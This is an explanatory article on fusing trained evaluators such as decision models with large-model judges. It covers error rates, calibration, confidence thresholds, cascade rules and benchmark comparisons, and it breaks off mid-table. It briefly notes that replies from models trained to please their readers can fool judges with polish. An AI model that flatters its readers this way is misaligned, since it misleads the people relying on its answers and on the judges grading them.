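# Combining a trained evaluator with a large-model judge: rules for merging their scores and for deciding which to trust

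## The two kinds of judge and how their errors are counted

Developers of AI systems grade outputs to compare models, to supply rewards during training, and to catch bad replies before users see them. There are far more outputs than people can read, so two kinds of automatic judge do much of this work. A *trained evaluator* is a model trained to return a score or label directly, without written reasoning. An *LLM judge* is a general large language model (LLM), like the one behind ChatGPT, that a developer prompts with instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria) to grade an output. Teams with access to both need a *fusion rule*, a fixed procedure that turns the results of two or more judges into one score or verdict. Whether such a rule beats the better judge used alone depends on which kinds of error each judge makes and how often.

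### Trained evaluators

The simplest trained evaluator is a fine-tuned classifier. A developer takes an existing language model, often a small one, and trains it further on correctly labelled examples until it assigns high probability to the correct label. This can take little training. The documentation of Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, reports that Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, improved from 33% to 78% accuracy on one test of questions with fixed answers, and lists 40 minutes of training for a model of that size. Many classifiers serve a single purpose. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) mentions MiniCheck, a family of small fact-checkers that compare a claim with supplied evidence, and Luna-2, which attaches a separate light component to a small language model for each quality it measures.

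A reward model returns a number instead of a label. Developers train it on replies that people have ranked, so that the preferred reply gets the higher number, and its original use is to guide the training of chat models. Li and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each reply separately so that the two scores can be compared, and PairRM, which takes two replies together and ranks them. Neither takes a rubric, so their standard of quality comes from the preferences in their training data. Skywork's scores are not probabilities, so the study left them out of every measure that requires probabilities.

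The newest form is the decision model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as a classifier that returns probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no free text. TypeSafe launched the first prominent one, Jev, in September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists the three kinds of question it takes. Jev answers a yes/no question with a number between 0 and 1, a choice question with a probability for each option, and a score question with a position on a scale whose levels the user has described. One request can hold a document and a long list of such questions.

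A decision model is fast because it doesn't write out its answer. An ordinary LLM needs one pass through the network for every token (word fragment) it writes, which comes to 11 passes in an example from *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026). A decision model makes a single pass and compares only the permitted options. An ordinary LLM can do the same if all other tokens are blocked, but Tahir warns that the resulting probabilities mostly reflect how likely each token is to come next, not how likely the answer is to be right. Making them reflect the latter takes further training. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls TypeSafe's method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". The company has not disclosed the training data.

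Competitors followed within weeks. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported Microsoft's entry in October, and *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) announced Google's in November. Not all of these models are small. Decider, from the search company Perplexity, is a 27-billion-parameter LLM fine-tuned on 626,033 labelled rows, though it costs only $0.02 per million input tokens to run.

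### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. The developer writes the criteria in a prompt and rewrites it when the task changes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical criteria. The model may reason before it answers, and it usually returns a verdict with an explanation. The approach gained credibility from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (summarised in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, 2026).

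The term "LLM judge" covers many set-ups. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) built 60 judges by varying the detail of the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the underlying model. Each judge marked the same 600 answers as correct or incorrect, with the verified answer to compare against. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, but on 47 others fewer than nine in ten agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their LLM judges both on one criterion at a time and on the whole rubric at once, because both practices are in use.

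An LLM judge's grades tend to be coarser than their scale suggests. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, the ten grades formed only three distinguishable groups, roughly 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10. An 8 and a 9 from such a judge carry nearly the same information, which matters when averaging its grades with a trained evaluator's finer-grained scores. A developer can also ask an LLM judge to state a probability. The model generates that number like any other text, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that it is often too high.

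### Why teams combine them

The plainest reason to leave most items to the trained evaluator is cost, since doing so saves nearly all the money an LLM judge would charge for them. Li and colleagues measured a fee of $0.044 per thousand judgments for Jev and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, 277 times as much, with median response times of 0.15 and 1.89 seconds. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even three LLM judges from their vendors' lower-priced tiers cost 16 to 357 times as much as the two decision models they tested, and took 5 to 350 times as long.

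The other reason for combining the judges is that it may improve accuracy. One judge outputs probabilities in a single pass and the other reasons in words, so they might be expected to make errors on different items, in which case each could correct the other. The design of the two judges does not guarantee this, and Rao and Callison-Burch state it as a hypothesis to test.

### Counting errors

When a judge answers a yes/no question, such as whether a reply contains a factual error, an item is *positive* if it truly has the property and *negative* if it does not. In practice, human labels decide which items are positive, and those labels contain mistakes too. The *true positive rate* is the share of real positives that the judge labels correctly, and the *true negative rate* is the share of real negatives that it labels correctly. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity, and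 the machine-learning literature often calls the first one recall. Subtracting each rate from 1 gives the two error rates, which are the share of positives the judge misses and the share of negatives it wrongly labels positive. *Prevalence* is the share of positives among the items judged.

In a hypothetical example, the trained evaluator has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.80, and the LLM judge's rates are 0.70 and 0.95, respectively. Both grade the same 1,000 items, of which 200 are positive.

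| Trained evaluator | Verdict "yes" | Verdict "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly negative | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

| LLM judge | Verdict "yes" | Verdict "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Truly negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The trained evaluator is right on 180 + 640 = 820 items, an accuracy of 82%. The LLM judge is right on 140 + 760 = 900, or 90%. The LLM judge misses three times as many positives, but it is more accurate overall because it handles negatives better and they are four times as common here. With 500 positives in the thousand, the trained evaluator would score 85% and the LLM judge 82.5%. They tie when about 43% of the items are positive. Accuracy therefore depends on the set of items as well as the judge. The separate rates for positives and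 negatives come closer to describing the judge itself, though they too can shift when the items get harder.

Prevalence also affects how likely a verdict is to be right. The *predictive value* of a "yes", also called precision, is the probability that the "yes" is right, and a "no" has its own predictive value. For the trained evaluator's "yes", it is 180 out of 340. Test sets often have a higher share of positives than real traffic, and the difference can be very large. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test for spotting money laundering in transaction records, keeps only a sample of the lawful transactions. In one of its data sets, one false alarm in a sampled group counts as about 470 when the results are scaled back to the full data.

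The tables show a further distortion. The trained evaluator reports 340 positives and the LLM judge 180, when there are 200. In general,

reported share = false alarm rate + (true positive rate − false alarm rate) × prevalence,

which gives 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.34 for the trained evaluator. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small set of items with trusted labels and uses this formula to adjust the pass mark of a test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how the bias changes sign. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Such a judge would give a system with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% a score of 87%.

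The two tables don't show how the judges' mistakes overlap. A *shared error* is an item on which both judges give the same wrong verdict. The judges above could have anywhere from no shared errors to 60 (40 false alarms and 20 misses) and still produce the same two tables.

Studies also differ on which answer counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a correct answer, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a failure, and safety researchers usually use a harmful reply. Reversing the convention swaps the true positive and true negative rates. On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated (made-up) answers, Li and colleagues found that Jev caught 80.1% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 94.4% of the correct ones, against 79.6% and 97.1% for GPT-6. Jev's true positive rate is therefore 80.1% if a hallucination is the positive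 and 94.4% if a correct answer is. The convention also affects how a rule for combining verdicts is worded. "Flag the answer if either judge objects" is the same rule as "accept the answer only if both judges approve", so a recommendation to combine two verdicts with "or" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether "yes" means flag or accept.

### Thresholds, confidence and calibration

Many trained evaluators return a number between 0 and 1, which becomes a "yes" if it is at or above a *threshold* and a "no" if it is below. The usual default is 0.50. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, shows that this default can fail badly, using a model that gives every failed conversation a score of 0.40 and every good one 0.10. At a threshold of 0.30 the model makes no mistakes, but at 0.50 it misses every failed conversation. Real scores overlap, so lowering the threshold catches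 more positives but also produces more false alarms. The invented evaluator's rates of 0.90 and 0.80 therefore apply only at one threshold. Saha picks the threshold that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for the most promising models also requires at least 80% on each. An LLM judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants it stricter has to change the prompt.

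*Confidence* is the probability a judge gives to its own verdict, which is the largest of its label probabilities. If an evaluator puts the probability of "yes" at 0.05, its verdict is "no" and its confidence is 0.95. Li and colleagues use this definition. For yes/no questions, Rao and Callison-Burch instead use twice the distance of the "yes" probability from 0.5, which gives the same verdict a confidence of 0.90. Both definitions rank yes/no verdicts in the same order, but a threshold of 0.90 on the second scale corresponds to 0.95 on the first.

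*Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated judge gets 80% of the verdicts it gives with 0.8 confidence right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To compute it, the analyst groups verdicts by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It depends on both calibration and the judge's ability to tell cases apart.

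When deciding which verdicts to trust, the order of their confidences matters more than the exact values. The *AUROC of confidence* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct verdicts have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.60. The correct verdict ranks higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and an AUROC of 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. A judge that has 0.7 confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that gives 0.99 to each correct verdict and 0.98 to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but is terribly calibrated if it errs often. Papers also use AUROC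 to measure how well a score separates positives from negatives, and a judge can do well on that measure even if its confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong.

### The families of fusion rule

Some of the rules below come from work on other combinations of judges. *AMLworld-Compact* combines a conventional machine-learning scorer with an LLM, either by flagging whatever one of them flags or by sending the LLM the cases whose scores fall within a certain band. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions on company filings, averages the grades of three LLM judges with weights tuned to human labels, and keeps every type of error that any judge names. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives several judges' decisions and critiques to another LLM. These rules also apply to a trained evaluator paired with an LLM judge, although a trained evaluator has no critique to pass on.

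| Family | How it reaches one result |
|---|---|
| Choice by task | The developer picks one judge for each kind of task and uses it alone. |
| Threshold switching (cascade) | The trained evaluator's verdict stands if its confidence reaches a threshold; otherwise the item goes to the LLM judge (the *fallback*), whose verdict replaces it. |
| Averaging | Both judges score every item, and the result is the plain or weighted mean. |
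| Either or both | The result is "yes" if at least one judge gives "yes", or only if both do. |
| Trust by verdict | The weight of a judge's verdict depends on whether it is a "yes" or a "no". |
| Majority vote | Three or more judges vote, and the commonest verdict wins. |
| LLM as fuser | A further LLM reads the judges' verdicts and any critiques, then decides. |

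## The case for choosing one judge for each kind of task

A developer can avoid combining verdicts by using only one judge for each kind of task. The main advantage is that there is less to validate. Anyone who relies on a judge has to measure its error rates against trusted labels, and measure them again when the vendor updates the model or the outputs change. A second judge doubles that work. The rule for combining the two also needs checking, because its thresholds or weights have to come from labelled items that both judges have graded. A team with one judge also has fewer possible causes to check when results start to look wrong.

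A second judge may not be worth this effort. It can correct only the items that the first judge gets wrong, and many tasks have few of these. It also has to avoid making the same mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges grading against rubrics repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Once a team knows that one judge is good enough at a task, the simplest policy is to use that judge alone.

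Researchers disagree about which judge to choose. Some argue that training makes an evaluator too narrow to replace a strong general model, but others have built small evaluators that match or beat such models on a single fixed task.

### Trained evaluators as narrow classifiers

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) makes the case against trained evaluators. The study tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned for judging. Their developers had reported accuracy close to that of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some of these models write an explanation as well as a score, so they fit the definition of a trained evaluator only loosely, but the argument is about what fine-tuning does to a model.

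The first test ran each judge on the others' test sets. Prometheus was trained to grade single replies, and on its own test its grades correlated better with the reference scores than GPT-4's did (0.86 against 0.74). On JudgeLM's test, where it had to choose between two replies, it was right only 25% of the time. Grading each reply separately and comparing the grades raised this to 54%, still far below GPT-4's 84%. JudgeLM's test favored GPT-4, however, because GPT-4 had produced the labels. On PandaLM's test, which has human labels, GPT-4's lead over PandaLM was smaller, at 76% to 69%.

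The second test used LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial pairs contain a correct reply and a wrong one that is more fluent or more detailed. The four fine-tuned judges chose correctly on 17% to 47% of these pairs, worse than guessing, while GPT-4 chose correctly on 64% to 77%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned judges had learned to favor polished replies.

They also found that instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned judges. Auto-J scored 58% on HaluEval's question-answering items with a prompt that asked about factual accuracy, and 60% with its ordinary prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format when asked to reason before answering. The evidence is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, because a safety-specific prompt raised Auto-J from 72% to 87% on one set of pairs, and adding worked examples to the prompt worsened the performance of GPT-4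 as well as the fine-tuned judges.

To explain these failures, the researchers trained three new judges on each model's training data. One generated its verdict as text, one was the same language model with a plain classification layer, and one was DeBERTa, a classifier about twenty times smaller. On JudgeLM's test, all three scored between 81% and 83%. On Prometheus's test, their predictions correlated at 0.95 or above with one another but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Generating text added almost nothing, which supports the claim that a fine-tuned judge is in effect a task-specific classifier. The researchers' own remedy was a cascade that sent GPT-4 the half of the items with the least confident verdicts.

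Later work mostly supports the claim about narrowness. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested three safety classifiers and a newer version of Prometheus on the researchers' own criteria. On average, all four did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size with a basic prompt, though the researchers still consider them suitable for their intended uses. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that even much larger specialised judges, with 70 billion parameters, were not consistently strong across four benchmarks.

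Trained evaluators can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on replies from older, weaker models. They then tested the judges on replies from newer, stronger models. On competition-style maths problems, every judge lost accuracy, and retraining on the stronger models' replies recovered up to 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions not in their training data. These judges wrote out their reasoning, so the figures may not carry over exactly to a plain classifier. Still, a team that chooses a trained evaluator for its simplicity should expect to retrain it as the models it grades improve.

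Decision models weaken the argument that a trained evaluator is tied to one grading scheme, as Prometheus was, because they read the criteria in each request. On HaluEval's question-answering items, Auto-J got 58% and GPT-4 got 73%. On a different sample of these items, Jev gets 87% and GPT-6 gets 88%. Polished wrong answers remain a weakness, as the results below show.

### Small evaluators on fixed tasks

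If a trained evaluator is a task-specific classifier, it should do well when the task never changes. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. They wrote 97 questions based on the service's website and collected seven answers to each from small open models. Expert annotators used a five-point scale to score every answer twice on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

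The measure of success was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The small evaluator scored 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the proprietary models, and 0.21 for GPT-5.2. Part of the gap is probably because the small model could learn from its training examples how these particular annotators used the scale, while the GPT models had to infer this from a written rubric. Learning from such examples is a real advantage for a team that wants to reproduce its own experts' grades.

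The size of the gap is less certain. Wang and Lee added reworded and reordered copies of each item to their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the training set may have contained near-copies of test items. A version trained without these copies, which should be less exposed to the problem, scored 0.44, still well above GPT-5 mini. But all of this evidence comes from one small subject area, and the comparison covers only OpenAI's models. On a public set of emotion labels, the same training method reached 82% accuracy, against 52% for the best GPT model.

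In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller evaluator, with 210 million parameters, for the narrower job of checking an answer against a supplied correct one. They collected answers from 36 models to questions from 15 benchmarks, had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark them right or wrong, and trained the evaluator on about a million of the marked answers. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the marks in a sample.

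On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the classifier's verdicts were 98.5% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the LLM judge Qwen3 14B and 98.3% for the LLM judge Gemma 3 12B. The classifier beat both by eight points on the test questions of SQuAD v2, a reading benchmark whose separate training questions were in its training data. On DROP, a reading test that was not in that data, it scored 88.2%, below both LLM judges, with Gemma at 92.5%. Nemotron produced the labels used for both training and scoring, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from having learned how strict Nemotron is. Reasoning before answering did not help the LLM judges, which makes sense when the correct answer is already in the prompt.

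The same experiments illustrate how narrow a fine-tuned evaluator can be. JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, judged only 44% of answers correctly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the 210-million-parameter classifier judged 99% correctly. Both were fine-tuned as evaluators, but only the classifier had trained on this task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limit their claim to English questions with verifiable answers.

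These successes are compatible with what Huang and colleagues found, because a classifier can fail as a general substitute for GPT-4 and still be the best choice for a job that stays the same. The single judge need not be a trained evaluator. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters and no special training as a judge, gave the right verdict almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks. The gap between a model's accuracy on maths and on general tasks ranged from under 10 points to nearly 40, depending on the model family, so a good overall score is not enough to pick a judge for a particular task.

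In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) argues for choosing a judge separately for each criterion. Four small language models checked 49 replies against five regulatory criteria. Their agreement with the annotated answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and no model was best on every criterion. However, the 49 replies were spread over five criteria, so the ranking of the models on any one criterion rests on few examples.

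### Where Jev keeps up with GPT-6

Choosing by task requires a map of what each judge does well, and Li and colleagues drew one for Jev. They compared it with fourteen LLM judges and two reward models on 5,172 items. Most came from three public benchmarks:

- 1,500 pairs of replies from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning
- 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in which one reply is objectively correct and the other is not
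- 3,000 answers from HaluEval, judged against supplied evidence

For another 150 items, the task was to decide whether a reply's final answer matched a trusted reference, and the rest were easy controls. Jev and the LLM judges received the same instructions and returned a verdict with a probability for each label, but no explanation. The two reward models judged only the preference pairs. Most of the reasoning models, including GPT-6, ran at low effort, so the comparison may understate what they can do with more computation.

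On the benchmarks' own labels, Jev tied with GPT-6 on RewardBench at 92.5%. It was slightly behind on HaluEval (87.3% vs. 88.4%) and on final answers (94.0% vs. 96.7%), and far behind on JudgeBench (78.6% vs. 93.1%). Li and colleagues explain this pattern by what the judge has to do. It can read some verdicts off the text, such as whether a reply refuses a dangerous request or contradicts a supplied document, but it must derive others, for example by solving a problem or tracing a program to see which answer is right. The table regroups the items by skill and adds pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies writing style.

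| Skill | Items | Jev | GPT-6 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 1,272 | 86.1% | 83.9% | +2.2 (−0.6 to +5.1) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1,209 | 96.5% | 94.5% | +2.1 (−0.4 to +4.5) |
| Factuality with evidence | 3,000 | 87.3% | 88.4% | −1.1 (−1.9 to −0.3) |
| Answering acceptable requests | 792 | 88.3% | 89.9% | −1.6 (−5.4 to +2.0) |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9% | 90.9% | −7.0 (−13.3 to −0.7) |
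| Instruction following | 355 | 82.3% | 89.9% | −7.6 (−11.3 to −4.0) |
| Code | 1,302 | 78.8% | 91.7% | −12.9 (−18.1 to −7.8) |
| Maths | 1,179 | 81.8% | 96.2% | −14.3 (−18.8 to −10.1) |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% | −27.6 (−36.7 to −18.4) |

In the first four rows, Jev and GPT-6 are within about two points of each other. Jev trails by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic. On instruction following, Jev matches GPT-6 on LLMBar's natural pairs but trails by 18 points on adversarial pairs whose wrong reply answers a similar but different instruction.

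Other evaluations suggest that Jev's accuracy depends on the task. *Jev-ToM* (2026) summarises one on 37 datasets, in which Jev did well on many datasets but less well with some sets of labels. In another, on social science annotation, Jev fell well short of the best LLMs on many tasks.

#### Difficulty

Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by counting how many of the other thirteen LLM judges got it wrong.

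| Other judges wrong (of 13) | Items | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

GPT-6's whole advantage comes from the 614 items, about an eighth of the total, that between three and nine of the other judges missed. Paying for it doesn't improve results on the easiest two-thirds of the items or on the hardest ones, many of which have doubtful labels.

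#### Misleading style

RM-Bench presents each right and wrong answer in three styles, from concise to heavily formatted, to separate the effect of style from that of content. When both answers had the same style, Jev chose correctly 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Skywork, the reward model, fell from 87.3% to 70.6%, although it had beaten both of them on RewardBench with 94.0%. Trained evaluators in 2026 therefore still have the weakness for polish that Huang and colleagues criticized, though less severely than the four they tested. This weakness matters to a team grading replies from models trained to please their readers, even on chat, where Jev does well on average. On chat pairs, Jev led GPT-6 by 10 points when the better answer was more elaborate, but trailed it by 9 when the worse answer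 was more elaborate.

#### Prose without a reference

For some tasks no available judge is good enough. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether general replies contained made-up facts, with no document to check them against. Human annotators had found made-up facts in half of the 200 replies, so guessing would score 50%. The three judges scored 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0%. When given a source document and a summary of it, all three scored between 69% and 70%. Neither test included GPT-6.

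#### Checking the disputed labels

Errors in the benchmarks' labels could create or hide a gap between two judges. Li and colleagues therefore reviewed all 163 items in a 990-item subset on which Jev or GPT-6 had contradicted the label, along with 20 controls. The first reviewer, a human, saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. An LLM then repeated the review, and one of the paper's authors settled the 39 items on which the two disagreed.

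GPT-6 kept its lead on JudgeBench after the review. Of the 69 items on which only one of the two judges had matched the label, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one, and reached no decision on 11. On the easier benchmarks, GPT-6 did better under the review than under the labels. Its lead in the RewardBench subset grew from 1.3 points to 3.0, and on HaluEval it went from 0.8 points behind Jev to 2.5 points ahead. HaluEval's labels were poor on the hardest items. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of them, and the reviewers decided that the judges were right on 24 of those.

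Three points is therefore a safer estimate than two for the gap between Jev and GPT-6 on these easier tasks. The estimate is still approximate because the reviewers belonged to the research team and the LLM had replaced a planned second human reviewer. On RewardBench, the LLM and the first reviewer agreed on only 58% of the items.

#### What kind of model Jev is

TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size, architecture or training data. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, quotes the company's description of Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". The comparison with GPT-6 is therefore between a cheap service and an expensive one, and it can't show what a small model can do. Outside researchers also can't rule out that Jev saw some of the benchmark items during training.

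Li and colleagues ran 21 open decision models on the same items, and six came within sampling error of Jev's 88.3% on the three public benchmarks combined. The best, Perplexity's Decider, scored 89.0%. Reaching Jev's accuracy therefore doesn't require anything only TypeSafe has, but most of the open models that came close have 27 billion parameters or more. A public leaderboard of decision models barely predicted which would do well (a rank correlation of 0.12), so a team that wants to rely on an open model has to test it on its own task.

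### Mixed workloads

Choosing a judge by task works well if all the items in a task make similar demands on the judge. It can fail badly if they don't. For example, a developer would probably describe both RewardBench's code-repair pairs and JudgeBench's programming problems as "judging code". On the code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, Jev scored 100% and GPT-6 99.3%. On the programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does, Jev scored 76.2% and GPT-6 97.6%.

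Suppose a batch of 1,000 code items contains 700 of the first kind and 300 of the second, and each judge is as accurate as it was in the study. At the average fees, Jev alone would get about 929 right for $0.04, and GPT-6 alone would get 988 right for $12.18. Sending only the 300 harder items to GPT-6 and the rest to Jev would get 993 right for about $3.70. That is 64 more than Jev alone would get right, and slightly more than GPT-6 alone would, for less than a third of GPT-6's price.

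Dividing the task more finely would help only if the developer could sort the items in advance. The developer can sometimes see what kind of problem an item is, but difficulty also varies within each kind. Jev was right on 275 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, so choosing GPT-6 for that benchmark means paying its fee 350 times to gain 51 correct verdicts. The difficulty groups in the table above would identify many of the items worth paying for, but building them required the correct labels and the verdicts of thirteen other judges, which a developer doesn't have when an item arrives. Li and colleagues instead sorted the items by Jev's confidence. Their cascade slightly exceeded GPT-6's accuracy on held-out pairs at 41% of its fee.

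## Passing only uncertain verdicts to the large judge

Threshold switching doesn't require anyone to sort the items in advance. The trained evaluator grades everything, and the LLM judge sees only the items on which the evaluator's confidence is low. The one-sided form of the rule has three steps:

1. The trained evaluator grades the item.
2. If its confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict is final.
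3. If not, the LLM judge grades the item without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict is final.

For a pair of replies, Li and colleagues also have Jev grade the pair twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities before applying the threshold. If Jev gives reply A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the average is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.90, that is too low, so the pair goes to the large judge.

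The two-sided form applies to yes/no questions and uses the score itself. The developer sets a low and a high cut-off. A score at or above the high one counts as a "yes", a score at or below the low one counts as a "no", and anything in between goes to the LLM judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes this version for software agents that must approve or block an action. Cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.90 give almost exactly the same result as a one-sided threshold of 0.90. The two-sided form is useful when the cut-offs are asymmetrical. A team screening for harmful replies might use 0.02 and 0.80, so that clearing a reply takes more certainty than flagging it.

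Separate cut-offs also have a statistical justification. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the probabilities contain estimation errors, a single threshold is no longer the best choice, and a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off. Its tests used remote-sensing images, but every judge's probabilities contain such errors.

The same model can serve as the fallback. In *CAMEL* (2026), one model gives an immediate verdict, then writes out its reasoning and a second verdict only if the first verdict's probability margin was too small.

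A cascade runs the first judge on every item and the second only on the items passed on. Its average fee per item is therefore C₁ + αC₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the two judges' fees and α is the share of items passed on. Roitman's formula leaves out the first judge's fee on the items passed on. This omission makes little difference with Jev and GPT-6, but it would matter if the first judge cost a third as much as the second.

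### When a call is worth its price

The rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

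The threshold depends on the loss from an error, L, and the loss from a rejection, r. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the principle that a classifier should reject an input when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the classifier's answer is right with probability q, predicting has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, so the classifier should reject when q < 1 − r/L.

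Chow's model charges the same amount for every rejection, whatever happens to the input afterwards. In a cascade, the input goes to a second judge, which charges a fee c and may also be wrong. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the first judge and the fallback are right about a particular item. The expected costs are:

- keeping the first verdict: (1 − q₁)L
- passing the item on: c + (1 − q₂)L

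Passing it on is cheaper when

(q₂ − q₁)L > c.

The left side is the expected cost of the error avoided, and the right side is the price of the call. The first judge's fee doesn't appear because the developer has already paid it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no rule for a two-model cascade has a lower expected cost than this one.

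A developer doesn't know q₂ for an item before paying for the call. The simplest assumption is that the fallback is equally reliable on every item, which turns the condition into a confidence threshold, q₁ < q₂ − c/L. If GPT-6 is right 95% of the time and charges its average fee of about $0.012, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 when a wrong verdict costs the team $0.10, and 0.94 when it costs $1. If a wrong verdict costs less than about 2.7 cents, the threshold falls below 0.5 and no yes/no item is worth passing on. The threshold never exceeds 0.95, however costly errors are, because above that level the call would replace a verdict with a less reliable one.

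This calculation needs well-calibrated confidence, and it depends on the assumption about the fallback. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the assumption can be weaker. The first judge's confidence is enough if ranking the items by q₁ gives the same order as ranking them by q₁ − q₂. They identified three situations in which it may not be enough:

- The fallback is a specialist. Low confidence then sends it many items outside its specialty, on which it may do worse than the first judge.
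- Some labels are close to random. The first judge is unsure about those items, but the fallback can't match their labels any better.
- The data have changed since training, so the first judge's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy.

To fix this, they train a small additional model to predict how much the fallback would improve on the first verdict, using labelled items that both the first model and the fallback have graded.

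A team that tunes a cascade's threshold on noisy labels can easily end up paying for large-judge calls that improve nothing. Li and colleagues found that many of HaluEval's doubtful labels belong to answers on which Jev has low confidence. On the benchmark's own labels, their cascade needed a threshold of 0.99 to match GPT-6, and it sent 31% of the 3,000 answers to the large judge. On the 240 answers with reviewed labels, a threshold of 0.80 was enough, and it sent only 11%. The two sets of answers differ, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

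### What determines a cascade's accuracy

A short calculation shows when a cascade beats its fallback. On every item passed on, the cascade's verdict is the fallback's verdict, so the two are equally accurate there. Any difference must come from the items the first judge keeps. Among those, items that both judges get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. Therefore

cascade accuracy − fallback accuracy = share of all items that are kept and only the first judge gets right − share that are kept and only the fallback gets right.

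By the same reasoning, only the items passed on can make the cascade's accuracy differ from the first judge's. The cascade's lead is the share of all items that are passed on and that only the fallback gets right, minus the share that are passed on and that only the first judge gets right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, the first judge keeps 700 and passes on 300:

| | Kept | Passed on | Total |
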